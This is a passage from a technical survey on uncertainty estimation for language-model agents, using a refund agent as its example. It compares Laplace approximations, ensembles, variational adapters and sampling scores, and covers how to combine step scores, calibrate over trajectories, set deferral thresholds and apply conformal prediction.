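| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| BLoB | 4.5 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
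| Laplace | 5.7 | 18.3 | 31.9 | 42.9 | 45.7 |

The larger Laplace models must have been badly underconfident. At 8 billion weights, the model answered 88% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 12 points of the 43-point calibration error. An agent that deferred whenever its confidence fell below 80% would probably hand over most of its easy cases. A prior precision set too low would produce this pattern, and Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code without tuning them for the new models. The models could still rank cases well if their underconfidence were uniform, but the benchmark did not measure AUROC for errors.

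In one of two other experiments that came closer to deferral, the researchers added increasing noise to radiology images and asked yes-or-no questions about them. At the highest noise level, ordinary fine-tuning left the model confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace gave much higher uncertainty. Temperature scaling was again competitive with these methods.

The other experiment tested active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples a person labels next. The task was to match a plotted curve to one of four equations. Each adapter started with ten labelled examples. In every round, the system scored 1,000 unlabelled examples, added labels for the ten with the highest scores and trained a new adapter from scratch. The Bayesian methods scored examples by mutual information, and all except Laplace reached a better negative log-likelihood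 than ordinary fine-tuning. ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that such small training sets gave Laplace a poor estimate of the curvature.

This matters for a new refund agent, which also starts with few decided cases. Still, the goal in active learning is to choose cases that will teach the model something, whereas deferral requires finding the cases it is about to get wrong. The benchmark includes no deferral tasks and no agents that act over several steps.

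Laplace also used far more memory than the other methods when answering queries, and the gap widened with model size. The sampling methods needed about as much memory as one ordinary adapter because they ran their ten passes one after another. Both Laplace and the sampling methods were slower than a single ordinary pass. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB are the most promising methods, and that temperature scaling is the simpler choice for anyone who only wants good calibration.

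### An earlier comparison that favoured Laplace

Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, found a better result for curvature. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to decide whether to publish user comments. Publishing a harmless comment earned 1 point, publishing a toxic one lost half a point, and withholding a comment earned half a point either way. The model got feedback only on the action it took, a set-up called a contextual bandit.

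Felicioni and colleagues compared a last-layer Laplace approximation, a diagonal Laplace approximation, dropout and epinets. An epinet is a small extra network that receives a random input, so that different random inputs give different predictions. The study's baseline agent always took the action with the highest predicted reward. The other agents used Thompson sampling, which draws one set of weights from the posterior and takes the action that is best under that draw.

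Last-layer Laplace had the lowest regret on all four text datasets, with epinets slightly behind. Dropout beat the baseline on two datasets and the diagonal approximation on three. Last-layer Laplace also did best in a test with a 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. The comparison left out ensembles because they require several training runs.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Thompson sampling also uses uncertainty for a different purpose, since it sometimes publishes a doubtful comment to learn from the outcome, whereas a deferring agent would send that comment to a person. Still, the experiments show that a last-layer posterior can contain useful information about what a text model has not yet learned.

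### Disagreement in larger models

Ensembles may become worse at signaling epistemic uncertainty as models get larger. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained groups of ten networks to recognize handwritten digits, with a different network width for each group. The wider networks were about as accurate as the narrow ones but disagreed less, even on pictures of clothing and house numbers, which were not in their training data.

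Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network behaves like an ensemble internally because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks is therefore an ensemble of ensembles. For the gift subscription, individual versions give 0.99 or 0.01, but the average of 25 versions is usually within about 0.1 of 0.5, so two such averages differ little. The uncertainty remains, since each average is near 0.5, but it now looks aleatoric, like the uncertainty about the lamp-or-kettle message.

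To test this idea, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by masking different parts of it. They disagreed with each other nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. However, the procedure selected masks that made the smaller networks differ, which may have created some of this disagreement. Kirsch accepts that the result doesn't prove the explanation.

Less disagreement doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse. On the digits, AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly as the networks got wider. In a separate test, Kirsch combined 24 image classifiers into increasingly large groups and measured disagreement between the groups. AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images slowly fell as the groups grew. A shop that moves to a larger model would at least need to reset its threshold.

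Later tests have given mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that epistemic uncertainty fell with size in vision transformers. In ResNets, an older type of image classifier, it rose under a variational method and stayed roughly flat under dropout. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks for graph data had different weights but computed almost the same function. They still agreed when the data shifted and their errors grew.

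Rosso and colleagues also fitted a Laplace approximation to an adapter for Phi-2, a small language model. The uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They attribute this to the much larger pretraining dataset, but a prior precision far above the adapter's curvature would have the same effect. Either way, the uncertainty score would not have fallen as a shop added decided cases.

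In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) report the largest test on language models. They compared models of similar size from several public families, along with small models they trained themselves. They split a model's avoidable loss into the part that averaging the ensemble's predictions removes and the part that remains because the members share errors. The removable part equals a measure of the members' disagreement.

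The fitted curves for the public families imply that a tenfold increase in model size reduces disagreement by 24% to 37%. The part of the avoidable loss that the models share falls faster, by 42% to 53%, so disagreement makes up a growing fraction of the avoidable loss. How fast this fraction grows depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. Among the larger public models, disagreement also predicted which passages had the most avoidable loss better than a single model's entropy did. This result is more favorable to ensembles than Kirsch's.

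The benefit depends on training the members separately from the beginning. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues let some models share the first part of their training and then continue on their own with the data in different orders. If $b$ is the length of the shared part and $T$ the length of the whole run, the fraction of disagreement lost was about

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Splitting a training run into separate ensemble members halfway through loses 63% of the disagreement between them, and splitting with a tenth of the run left loses about 82%. Adapters trained on a shared late checkpoint had a quarter to half as much disagreement as full models that continued training from the same checkpoint. Most organizations could afford only the adapter version.

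Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect a similar limit for methods that approximate the posterior around one solution, including Laplace, but they did not test any. The comparison isn't exact, because lowering the prior precision can make a Laplace variance arbitrarily large, so its overall size need not shrink. However, a local Gaussian can't capture the different answers that a separate training run might have reached.

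### The best case for each approach

When enough compute is available, an ensemble is arguably the best way to represent rival explanations. It needs no second derivatives and doesn't assume that the loss is quadratic. Each member can score a drafted answer in one forward pass. The main objection is the amount of compute an ensemble requires. In most of the comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, a single larger model had a lower loss than an ensemble with the same total number of weights, so using the larger model might prevent more mistakes.

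Unlike ensembles and curvature methods, output sampling works with a closed model that returns only text. It also compares whole answers by meaning, which suits free text. But it has to generate each answer separately, and with 16 answers, as in the experiments by Tan and colleagues, there are 120 pairs to compare. An agent must sample proposed actions without carrying them out, because repeating an action such as issuing a refund would repeat its effects.

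Variational adapters perform best overall in the Bayesian Adaptation Gym. They learn their uncertainty during training, so a team has to choose this method before it trains the adapter.

Curvature needs only one trained model and no resampled answers, so a developer can add it to an agent already in use if the training cases are still available. The closed formula also gives the same score each time for the same request. A variance estimated from ten random draws is typically off by about 47% if the draws are Gaussian. With separate draws for each request, the agent would rank a request with a true logit variance of 0.50 above one with 0.74 more than a quarter of the time.

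Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for Laplace in *Bayesian-LoRA*, where they fine-tuned two larger models on mathematics problems. For the 14-billion-weight model, Laplace reduced the calibration error from 12.2% to 7.1%, compared with 10.7% for temperature scaling and 8.4% for BLoB. For a 30-billion-weight model, it reduced the error from 9.0% to 7.1%, about the same as BLoB. The researchers' own variational method had even lower errors, 5.8% and 6.3%. These gains are in calibration, so they don't establish that Laplace would choose the right cases to defer.

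A method that uses only one model can still be slow to query. On WinoGrande, Lin, Guan and colleagues found that Laplace added 12% to training time but made each query take 4.4 times as long as with an ordinary adapter. Restricting it to the last layer reduced this to 1.9 times. BLoB with four samples took 6.3 times as long, and an ensemble of three took three times as long to train and to query. Laplace used almost no extra memory in their tests, but they measured memory during training, while Samplawski and colleagues measured it during queries.

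| Method | Training cost | Query cost | Access needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | One full training run per member | One forward pass per member | Weights and training data | Errors that all members share |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run with dropout | One forward pass per draw | Weights | Variation need not reflect the amount of data |
| BLoB and ScalaBL | One modified adapter run | One forward pass per draw | Weights and training data | Other valleys and gaps in the frozen weights |
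| TFB | One adapter run and a short search | One forward pass per draw | Weights and a reference dataset | Which directions the data constrain |
| Laplace on an adapter | One adapter run and a curvature pass | One forward pass, plus one backward pass per output | Weights, gradients and training data | Other valleys and gaps in the frozen weights |
| Semantic entropy | None | Several new answers and comparisons of their meaning | Text output | Confident errors that repeat |
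| P(True) | None | One short extra query | Token probabilities | Errors that the model also accepts on review |
| Temperature scaling | Fitting one constant on labelled held-out cases | Almost none | Logits or token probabilities | Cannot change the ranking of two-way decisions |

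## Using a score at each step of an agent's task

To issue a refund, the agent usually reads the message, finds the order, checks the policy, perhaps looks up the delivery, and then pays. Each score compared so far applies to a single answer. To use one during a task, a developer has to decide which words to score and how to combine the scores from different steps, and needs to know whether stopping at an uncertain step would improve the result.

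### Reasoning, actions and arguments

At each step, a language-model agent typically writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a tool call that refunds 38 dollars on an order. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) compared how well scores computed from each of these two texts warn of a mistake. Qwen3-80B attempted 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. GPT-5.2 then labelled 1,555 of the 2,411 steps correct and 856 incorrect, for example because the agent kept returning to the same room. The table gives AUROCs for separating correct steps from incorrect ones.

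| Score | Computed on the action | Computed on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Sequence probability | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Scoring the action worked better, probably because a model can phrase the same thought in many ways, so its wording can vary even when the choice of action is clear. The gap is smallest for sequence probability, which isn't adjusted for length and may partly measure how long the reasoning is. The labels came from another model, GPT-5.2, so these figures measure agreement with its labels rather than with what helped the task.

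Reasoning can still be informative when a method measures something other than token probabilities. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin used a language model to compare how abstract or detailed the parts of a reasoning trace were. A classifier trained on how the level of abstraction rose and fell predicted the failures of software-engineering agents with an AUROC of 0.89. The method didn't work on some other models and questions.

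A curvature score should also leave out the reasoning, because extra words dilute the gradient, as they did in the 51-token refund message. The agent may be sure that it should issue a refund but unsure of the amount, so the amount in the tool call needs its own score.

### What a step's score takes for granted

A score at one step treats everything earlier in the transcript as given. Suppose the agent must classify a gift subscription as a digital product or a recurring service. The plausible versions of the network disagree, and the deployed version writes "digital product" in its notes. Six steps later it pays the refund under the rule for digital products, which every version would apply in the same way given that note. The score is high at the classification and low at the payment, although the payment is just as doubtful. A harness that checks the score only before a payment would miss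 the earlier disagreement.

The transcript also contains tool outputs, and no posterior over the weights can reveal errors in them, such as tracking data that is a day old. Lin and colleagues similarly warn that agents in a team may agree only because they share a training history. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent's uncertainty over the whole trajectory and treats the uncertainty of a single answer as the one-step case.

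### Combining the steps

The obvious ways to combine step scores are to take the average, the worst, the first or the last. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tried all four with five language models on four sets of tool-use tasks. In three of the sets, the agent served a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only the tokens of each action and measured how well the combined score predicted success on the whole task.

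The choice of rule could reverse the result. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, average sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.73, but the first step's probability had an AUROC of 0.23, so it tended to be higher on tasks that the model went on to fail. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest length-adjusted probability in the run had an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the telecoms tasks. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. Many of these are probably noise, since the airline set has only 50 tasks. But for 21 of them the whole 95% interval was below 0.5, and chance alone would produce only about six such cases.

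*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports similar failures for sequence probability, with AUROCs of 0.21 on airline tasks and 0.30 on shop tasks. It argues that methods should follow the dependencies between steps instead of treating a run as a simple chain. In the subscription example, the payment depends on the classification six steps earlier, not on the step just before it.

Bouchard and Chauhan also tested scores that need more computation. The averages below use the best variant of each type for each model and task set, picked after the results were known, so they overstate every type's performance.

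| Type of score | Extra computation per task | Average AUROC of the best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.628 |
| The model's assessment of its own transcript | One query | 0.691 |
| Agreement between the actions in repeated runs | Three full runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | Three full runs and three queries | 0.686 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three full runs and six text comparisons | 0.603 |

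Scores based on repeated runs did best, but they need finished runs, so they come too late for an agent to defer. In a test closer to what deferral needs, Bouchard and Chauhan froze the transcript and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action on the airline tasks. The best AUROC was 0.588. They warn that using any of these scores as a safety gate without testing it on the relevant model and tasks could create false assurance.

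### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated task

Calibrated confidence in each step isn't enough to determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 98% of the steps given 98% confidence succeed. Suppose an agent has calibrated confidence of 98% in each of a task's 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If errors are independent, the task succeeds with probability $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. If errors coincide, so that every step fails in one task out of fifty and no step fails in the others, it succeeds 98% of the time. If no two errors occur in the same task, it succeeds only 60% of the time.

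For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With more than two steps, pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate the exact chance that every step succeeds. That calculation multiplies together each step's chance of succeeding given that all the earlier ones did.

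Epistemic uncertainty is one reason errors coincide, because the agent uses the same weights for every decision. Suppose a task involves two gift subscriptions, "approve" is right for both, and the plausible versions are split between 0.99 and 0.01 as before. The chance of getting both right is 49%, because the shop has deployed a single version, which will probably get both right or both wrong. Multiplying the averages for the two steps, which are 0.5 each, would give only 25%.

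A curvature method can represent this dependence, at least in principle. If $J_s$ and $J_t$ are the gradients of the logits at two steps and $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the weights, the covariance between the two logits is

$$J_s\,\Sigma\,J_t^\top$$

In the two-weight model, two subscription decisions are perfectly correlated, while a subscription decision and a toaster decision are uncorrelated. A list of separate step scores omits these correlations.

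Lin and colleagues measured how strongly errors cluster by running Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld 512 times, with up to 50 steps per run. A hand-coded planner computed how many steps remained to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it didn't increase that number. Multiplying the steps' average success rates implied that 49% of runs would be error-free after 20 steps, but 62% were. After 50 steps, the implied share was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

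Overconfidence at individual steps can distort the estimate of a task's chance of success more than clustering does. If an agent reports 98% confidence at each of 20 steps but has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, multiplying its confidences gives a 67% chance of completing the task. The actual chance is 36% if errors are independent. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, its calibration error was 16–20% on single questions and 36–53% on whole chains, which were scored by multiplying the confidences.

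All these products also assume that a failed step ruins the task. Real agents can retry a lookup or undo a mistake, but on ALFWorld this rarely saved the task. Lin and colleagues located a first error in 201 of the Qwen runs. It came about a third of the way through on average, and the model's stated confidence at those steps averaged 86%. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of them succeeded, because undoing the damage used up the remaining steps.

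### Checking calibration along the way

Instead of multiplying step confidences, a developer can ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues call such a forecast calibrated if it matches the success rate at each point in the run separately. They also propose a single summary figure, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. It is the ordinary binned calibration error, computed on the forecasts from all steps of all runs together:

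$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{average forecast}_m\,\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of forecasts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. The measure needs only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to label individual steps.

Its weakness is that errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and collected 954 forecasts of its chances of success. The pooled error was 12.5%, but the forecasts were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 too high at the sixth. Recalibrating them cut the pooled error to 2.8% but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap for each part of the run. The table gives this gap in percentage points, with positive numbers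 indicating overconfidence.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts, and stronger models now exist. Still, all four models became more overconfident as the run went on. Long runs are mostly ones that are going badly, and the models' forecasts didn't account for this.

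On ALFWorld, a simple regression on the step number predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the models' own forecasts. On HotpotQA, where most runs were short, the regression was close to chance, and Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better. Any score for agents should have to beat this step-count baseline. A curvature score could look useful merely because failing runs produce long transcripts unlike anything in the training data, in which case counting steps would work as well without the extra computation.

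### Passing uncertain steps to a larger model

Piatrashyn and colleagues used their action scores to trigger a switch between models in ReDAct. A small model reasons and proposes an action. If the action's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the proposal. They set the threshold so that the large model would take over about five times per task, which came to roughly 15% of steps.

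On ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B completed 80.8% of tasks when perplexity triggered handovers to GPT-5.2, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone. Handing over steps at random at about the same rate gave 77.0%, so choosing the steps by uncertainty added about 4 points in this pairing. The bootstrapped standard deviations were 1.1 and 2.6 points, so the difference is only suggestive.

ReDAct defers to a larger model, not to a person. The larger model costs a few cents and answers in seconds, whereas a colleague has to stop other work and read the transcript. Deferring on 15% of the steps in a 20-step refund would interrupt that colleague three times. On ALFWorld, the trigger also fired mostly late in a run, because the small model grew more uncertain as a failing attempt went on. If errors come as early as Lin and colleagues found with other models, many of these deferrals would come after most of the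 damage was done.

### Where stepping in helps

A high chance of failure doesn't by itself justify interrupting the agent, because it may be too late to save the run, or the agent may be about to correct itself. The decision should depend on what Lin and colleagues call the intervention advantage, which is the expected result of stepping in now minus the expected result of letting the agent continue. This extends the cost rule for a single decision to a whole task.

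Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this difference directly. They collected 1,864 runs by two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, from WebShop, a simulated online store, and from AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. For every step except the last, they replayed the run up to that point, intervened and let the agent finish. They did this with four interventions:

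- an instruction to reflect on the goal,
- feedback from a critic,
- a next action written by a stronger model,
- advice based on past failures.

This produced about 82,000 continuations, none of which involved a person.

On AppWorld, a classifier that combined 14 uncertainty scores separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73. The scores were far worse at identifying where to intervene. Within each failed run, Li and colleagues ranked the steps by uncertainty and by how much an intervention there improved the result. When the intervention was advice based on past failures, the self-assessment score P(True) had the highest median correlation between the two rankings, at only 0.15. P(True) was also one of the weakest detectors of failing runs with Gemma, so a developer who chose a score by its AUROC for detecting failure would have rejected the one that best indicated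 when to intervene.

Finding the first mistake didn't show when to intervene either. In runs that could still be rescued, the first step a judge marked as wrong tended to come in the last third, while interventions helped most in the middle. This fits the ALFWorld result that runs with an early first error rarely succeed.

Interrupting a run that would have succeeded can only lower its score. On AppWorld, which is scored from 0 to 1, intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the score by an average of up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the intervention.

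Li and colleagues then trained a monitor called VoS, for Value of Steering, to predict the benefit itself.

1. At each step, the monitor receives the 14 uncertainty scores and the step number.
2. A regression, trained on the measured continuations, predicts how much an intervention at that step would change the final score.
3. During a live run, the monitor intervenes at the first step where the prediction reaches a threshold.
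4. A harm budget sets the threshold by limiting the share of successful runs that the monitor may disturb. With a budget of 10% and 200 successful training runs, the developer takes the highest prediction in each run and sets the threshold so that only 20 runs reach it.

Budgets between 5% and 30% were chosen based on performance on the training runs. A budget may not hold on new runs, because they may differ from the runs used to set the threshold.

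VoS improved on the unmodified agent in all 12 combinations of task set, agent, and live or after-the-fact use, by 7.8 percentage points on average. It beat the best of five earlier triggers, including ReDAct's, in 11 of the 12 combinations. The gains ranged from about 1 point for Qwen on AppWorld to 26 points for Qwen on ALFWorld when the monitor could review the finished run and roll it back. Intervening in every run would have lowered Qwen's performance on AppWorld by 9.9 points.

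Training on measured benefit, as VoS does, made the most difference in after-the-fact use. With Gemma on AppWorld, the unmodified agent completed 69.0% of tasks, compared with 69.3% with a monitor trained to predict failure and 73.4% with VoS. In live use, which is the relevant case for deferral, the gap between the failure monitor and VoS was much smaller (72.5% against 73.6%).

A shop could use a harm budget to limit how often the agent interrupts refunds that are going well. Most of the harm would be wasted time, because a colleague's answer would seldom ruin a good run the way an inserted message can. Training a full monitor of this kind is harder because it requires replaying tasks from every step, which a shop can do only in a simulated copy of its systems. All 14 input scores came from token probabilities, so adding a curvature score as a fifteenth would directly test whether it contributes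 anything.

### Direct tests of curvature

No published study appears to have used the curvature of a network's weights to decide when an agent should hand over to a person. The closest test comes from robotics. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a Laplace approximation to the last layer of pretrained robot policies, the networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements.

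These policies start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of movements over $T$ small steps, using the same weights each time. An earlier method, BayesDiff, treated the weights as if the robot drew new ones at every step. Suppose an error in the weights shifts each step by $e/T$, where $e$ has variance $\sigma^2$. With the same weights throughout, the shifts add up to $e$ and the variance is $\sigma^2$. With fresh weights at every step, the shifts partly cancel and the variance is only

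$$T \times \frac{\sigma^2}{T^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

So the reported uncertainty shrinks toward zero as the steps get finer. In a small demonstration with 100 steps, BayesDiff reported 1/46 of the variance that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found by simulating 4,000 draws of the weights. Their method, which tracks how the movement depends on the weights, came within 1% of the simulated variance. These steps all refine one burst of movement, but treating 20 decisions in a refund task as independent would be the same mistake.

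The experiments tested the score with three policies on three sets of manipulation tasks, both for detecting failures during a run and for choosing demonstrations for further training. The score was better calibrated than BayesDiff and matched or beat several other methods that work with a single trained policy. Its estimates improved when the last layer received extra features of the observation, which addresses the worry that earlier layers discard whatever made a case unfamiliar. These results are encouraging and suggest that curvature can signal failure in a system that acts over time. But the robots didn't ask anyone for help, so the experiments don't show that acting on the score improves outcomes.

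Older work uses sketched curvature as a monitor. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced SCOD, which flags an input when its gradient points away from the gradients seen in training. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) applied SCOD to TaxiNet, a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and classed inputs with high uncertainty as failures, again without a handover.

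*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) simulates a robot that uses a Laplace approximation to infer what a person wants from their past choices, and that can leave a decision to them. The paper proves that a robot with no representation of its uncertainty never defers. But the posterior is over the person's preferences, not a network's weights, so the simulation supports the logic of deferring but doesn't test whether a large model's curvature can be used to decide when to defer.

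Work on other epistemic scores is more advanced. EnsembleDAgger, one of the methods compared in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), has a robot ask a person to take control when the members of an ensemble disagree. The paper's own method needed significantly less human intervention than EnsembleDAgger. With that method, the robot could ask a clarifying question, and it requested physical help only when it couldn't produce a suitable movement.

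*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tested referral to a stronger robot policy as a stand-in for human help. Its score measures how far the policy's internal representation of a situation is from those of its training demonstrations, and requires only one policy and no gradients or curvature. On a standard set of household tasks, the score did about as well as a two-policy ensemble at choosing what to refer, and one version was up to 50 times faster. Keller and colleagues caution that a score can do well on this benchmark mostly by recognizing which tasks had few demonstrations. Within a single task, randomness in the robot's execution obscured most of the differences between situations. When they deliberately altered the camera view, the instruction or the robot's state, another version of the score chose what to refer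 better than the ensemble did. Anyone proposing a curvature-based score for agents should compare it with a distance score like this one, which is simpler to compute.

### Where the backward pass would go

For the refund agent, the natural place for a curvature score is between drafting an action and carrying it out.

1. The model writes its reasoning and drafts a tool call, which the harness holds back.
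2. The harness picks out the tokens that carry the decision.
3. A backward pass from those tokens gives the gradient $J$ with respect to the adapter weights, and the stored K-FAC matrices turn it into the variance $J\Sigma J^\top$.
4. If the resulting score is below the threshold, the harness executes the call. Otherwise it sends the case to a colleague, along with the draft and the transcript.

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the backward pass in the third step as a limitation of Laplace-LoRA when computing resources are scarce. For agents, this pass becomes more demanding as the transcript grows. A model normally stores its intermediate results for earlier text and processes only the new tokens at each step. But those stored results also depend on the adapter, so the backward pass must cover the whole transcript to compute an exact gradient.

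Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each of 20 steps adds 500, so the agent itself processes 12,000 tokens. The exact score needs both a forward and a backward pass. With the large model's weights frozen, the two passes take about the same amount of arithmetic per token.

| What the harness scores | Tokens processed for the score | Relative to the agent's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, through the whole transcript | 290,000 | 24 times |
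| Only the payment at step 20, through the whole transcript | 24,000 | 2 times |
| Every step, through that step's new tokens only | 20,000 | 1.7 times |

The delay would be smaller than these ratios suggest, because a model writes new tokens one at a time but can process existing text in parallel. Restricting the gradient to the new tokens avoids most of the computation, but it ignores uncertainty about how the agent understood the earlier messages, which was the source of the doubt in the subscription example.

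A last-layer score needs no backward pass. For one decision logit with 4,096 features, it takes about 17 million multiplications, or 0.2% of the work an 8-billion-weight model does to produce a single token. The shop could therefore compute a last-layer score at every step, keep the highest value so far so that a high early score still counts later, and compute the full adapter score only for actions the agent cannot undo.

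## Setting the threshold for deferral

A harness that scores each payment before making it also needs a threshold to compare the score with. A logit variance of 0.74 can't be called high or low on its own, because the scale depends largely on the prior precision. A threshold that works for one model can also fail on another, as Grünefeld and colleagues found with gradient scores. The shop therefore has to set its threshold from its own labelled cases.

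### From labelled cases to a threshold

1. The agent drafts actions on a sample of real tasks, and the harness records the score of each draft. A colleague marks each draft right or wrong without seeing the score.
2. The shop sorts the drafts from the highest score to the lowest.
3. For every possible threshold, it works out the share of drafts the agent would keep and the error rate among them. Plotting one against the other gives the error-coverage curve.
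4. It picks a point on the curve, either by cost or by how many cases its reviewers can handle.

Suppose the shop labels 1,000 steps and finds 60 wrong drafts. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Steps deferred | Wrong drafts caught | Error rate among the rest | Error rate in the newly deferred group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0% | n/a |
| Top 50 | 18 | 4.4% | 36% |
| Top 100 | 30 | 3.3% | 24% |
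| Top 200 | 42 | 2.3% | 12% |
| Top 400 | 54 | 1.0% | 6% |

Deferring the top 100 leaves 30 errors among 900 steps, or 3.3%. Deferring 100 steps at random would leave the error rate at 6%.

The last column determines the cheapest threshold. If an error costs $200, a review costs $5 and the colleague is wrong 2% of the time, deferring saves money when the agent's error rate is above 4.5%. The shop should defer the top 400 steps, since the last group this adds has a 6% error rate and the remaining 600 steps have a 1% error rate. The total cost is $4,800, compared with $6,900 for deferring 100 steps and $12,000 for deferring none. If a review cost $10, the break-even error rate would be 7%, and the shop should defer only the top 200.

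If staff can review only 100 of every 1,000 steps, the threshold goes between the scores of the 100th and 101st most uncertain steps. Another way to choose the threshold is to use a harm budget, like the one described for VoS.

The curve is only an estimate. Even if the 1,000 steps were independent, 30 errors in 900 would be compatible with a true error rate from about 2.3% to 4.7%. Steps from the same task are not independent, so the real range is wider.

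### When the errors that matter are rare

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 steps a day and 10 of them would be disastrous, such as refunding an entire day's orders. Suppose also that a detector catches 80% of the disastrous steps and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The detector would send people about 508 cases a day, 8 disastrous steps and 500 false alarms, so only about one case in 64 would be disastrous.

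At $5 per review, this costs about $2,540 a day, or $318 per disaster caught. That is worth paying if a disaster costs $10,000 and the reviewers notice the disasters they are shown. But after sixty harmless cases in a row, they may start approving without reading. If they miss half of the disasters they see, 6 of the 10 disasters each day get through.

For half of the referred cases to matter, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%, which would be hard to achieve with any score in the previous sections. Checking fewer steps is easier. If all 10 disasters occur among 500 large payments and account changes, and the detector checks only those, it refers about 33 cases a day, and one in four of them matters.

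Rare disasters also make the detector hard to calibrate. A sample of 1,000 steps would contain one disaster on average. Even if the shop collected ten disasters and the detector caught eight, the true recall could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a cut-off with a guarantee about new cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots whose plans come from a language model. In one example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The paper's method, KnowNo, has four steps.

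1. The model writes four candidate actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability.
2. Beforehand, people have labelled the correct option in $N$ calibration scenarios. Each scenario gets a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. The calibration quantile $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores, where $\epsilon$ is the failure rate the user will tolerate.
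4. In a new scenario, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$. If the set has exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct option with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. With 19 calibration scenarios and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, for example, $\hat q$ is the 18th smallest score. If the new scenario comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than $\hat q$ is at least 18 in 20.

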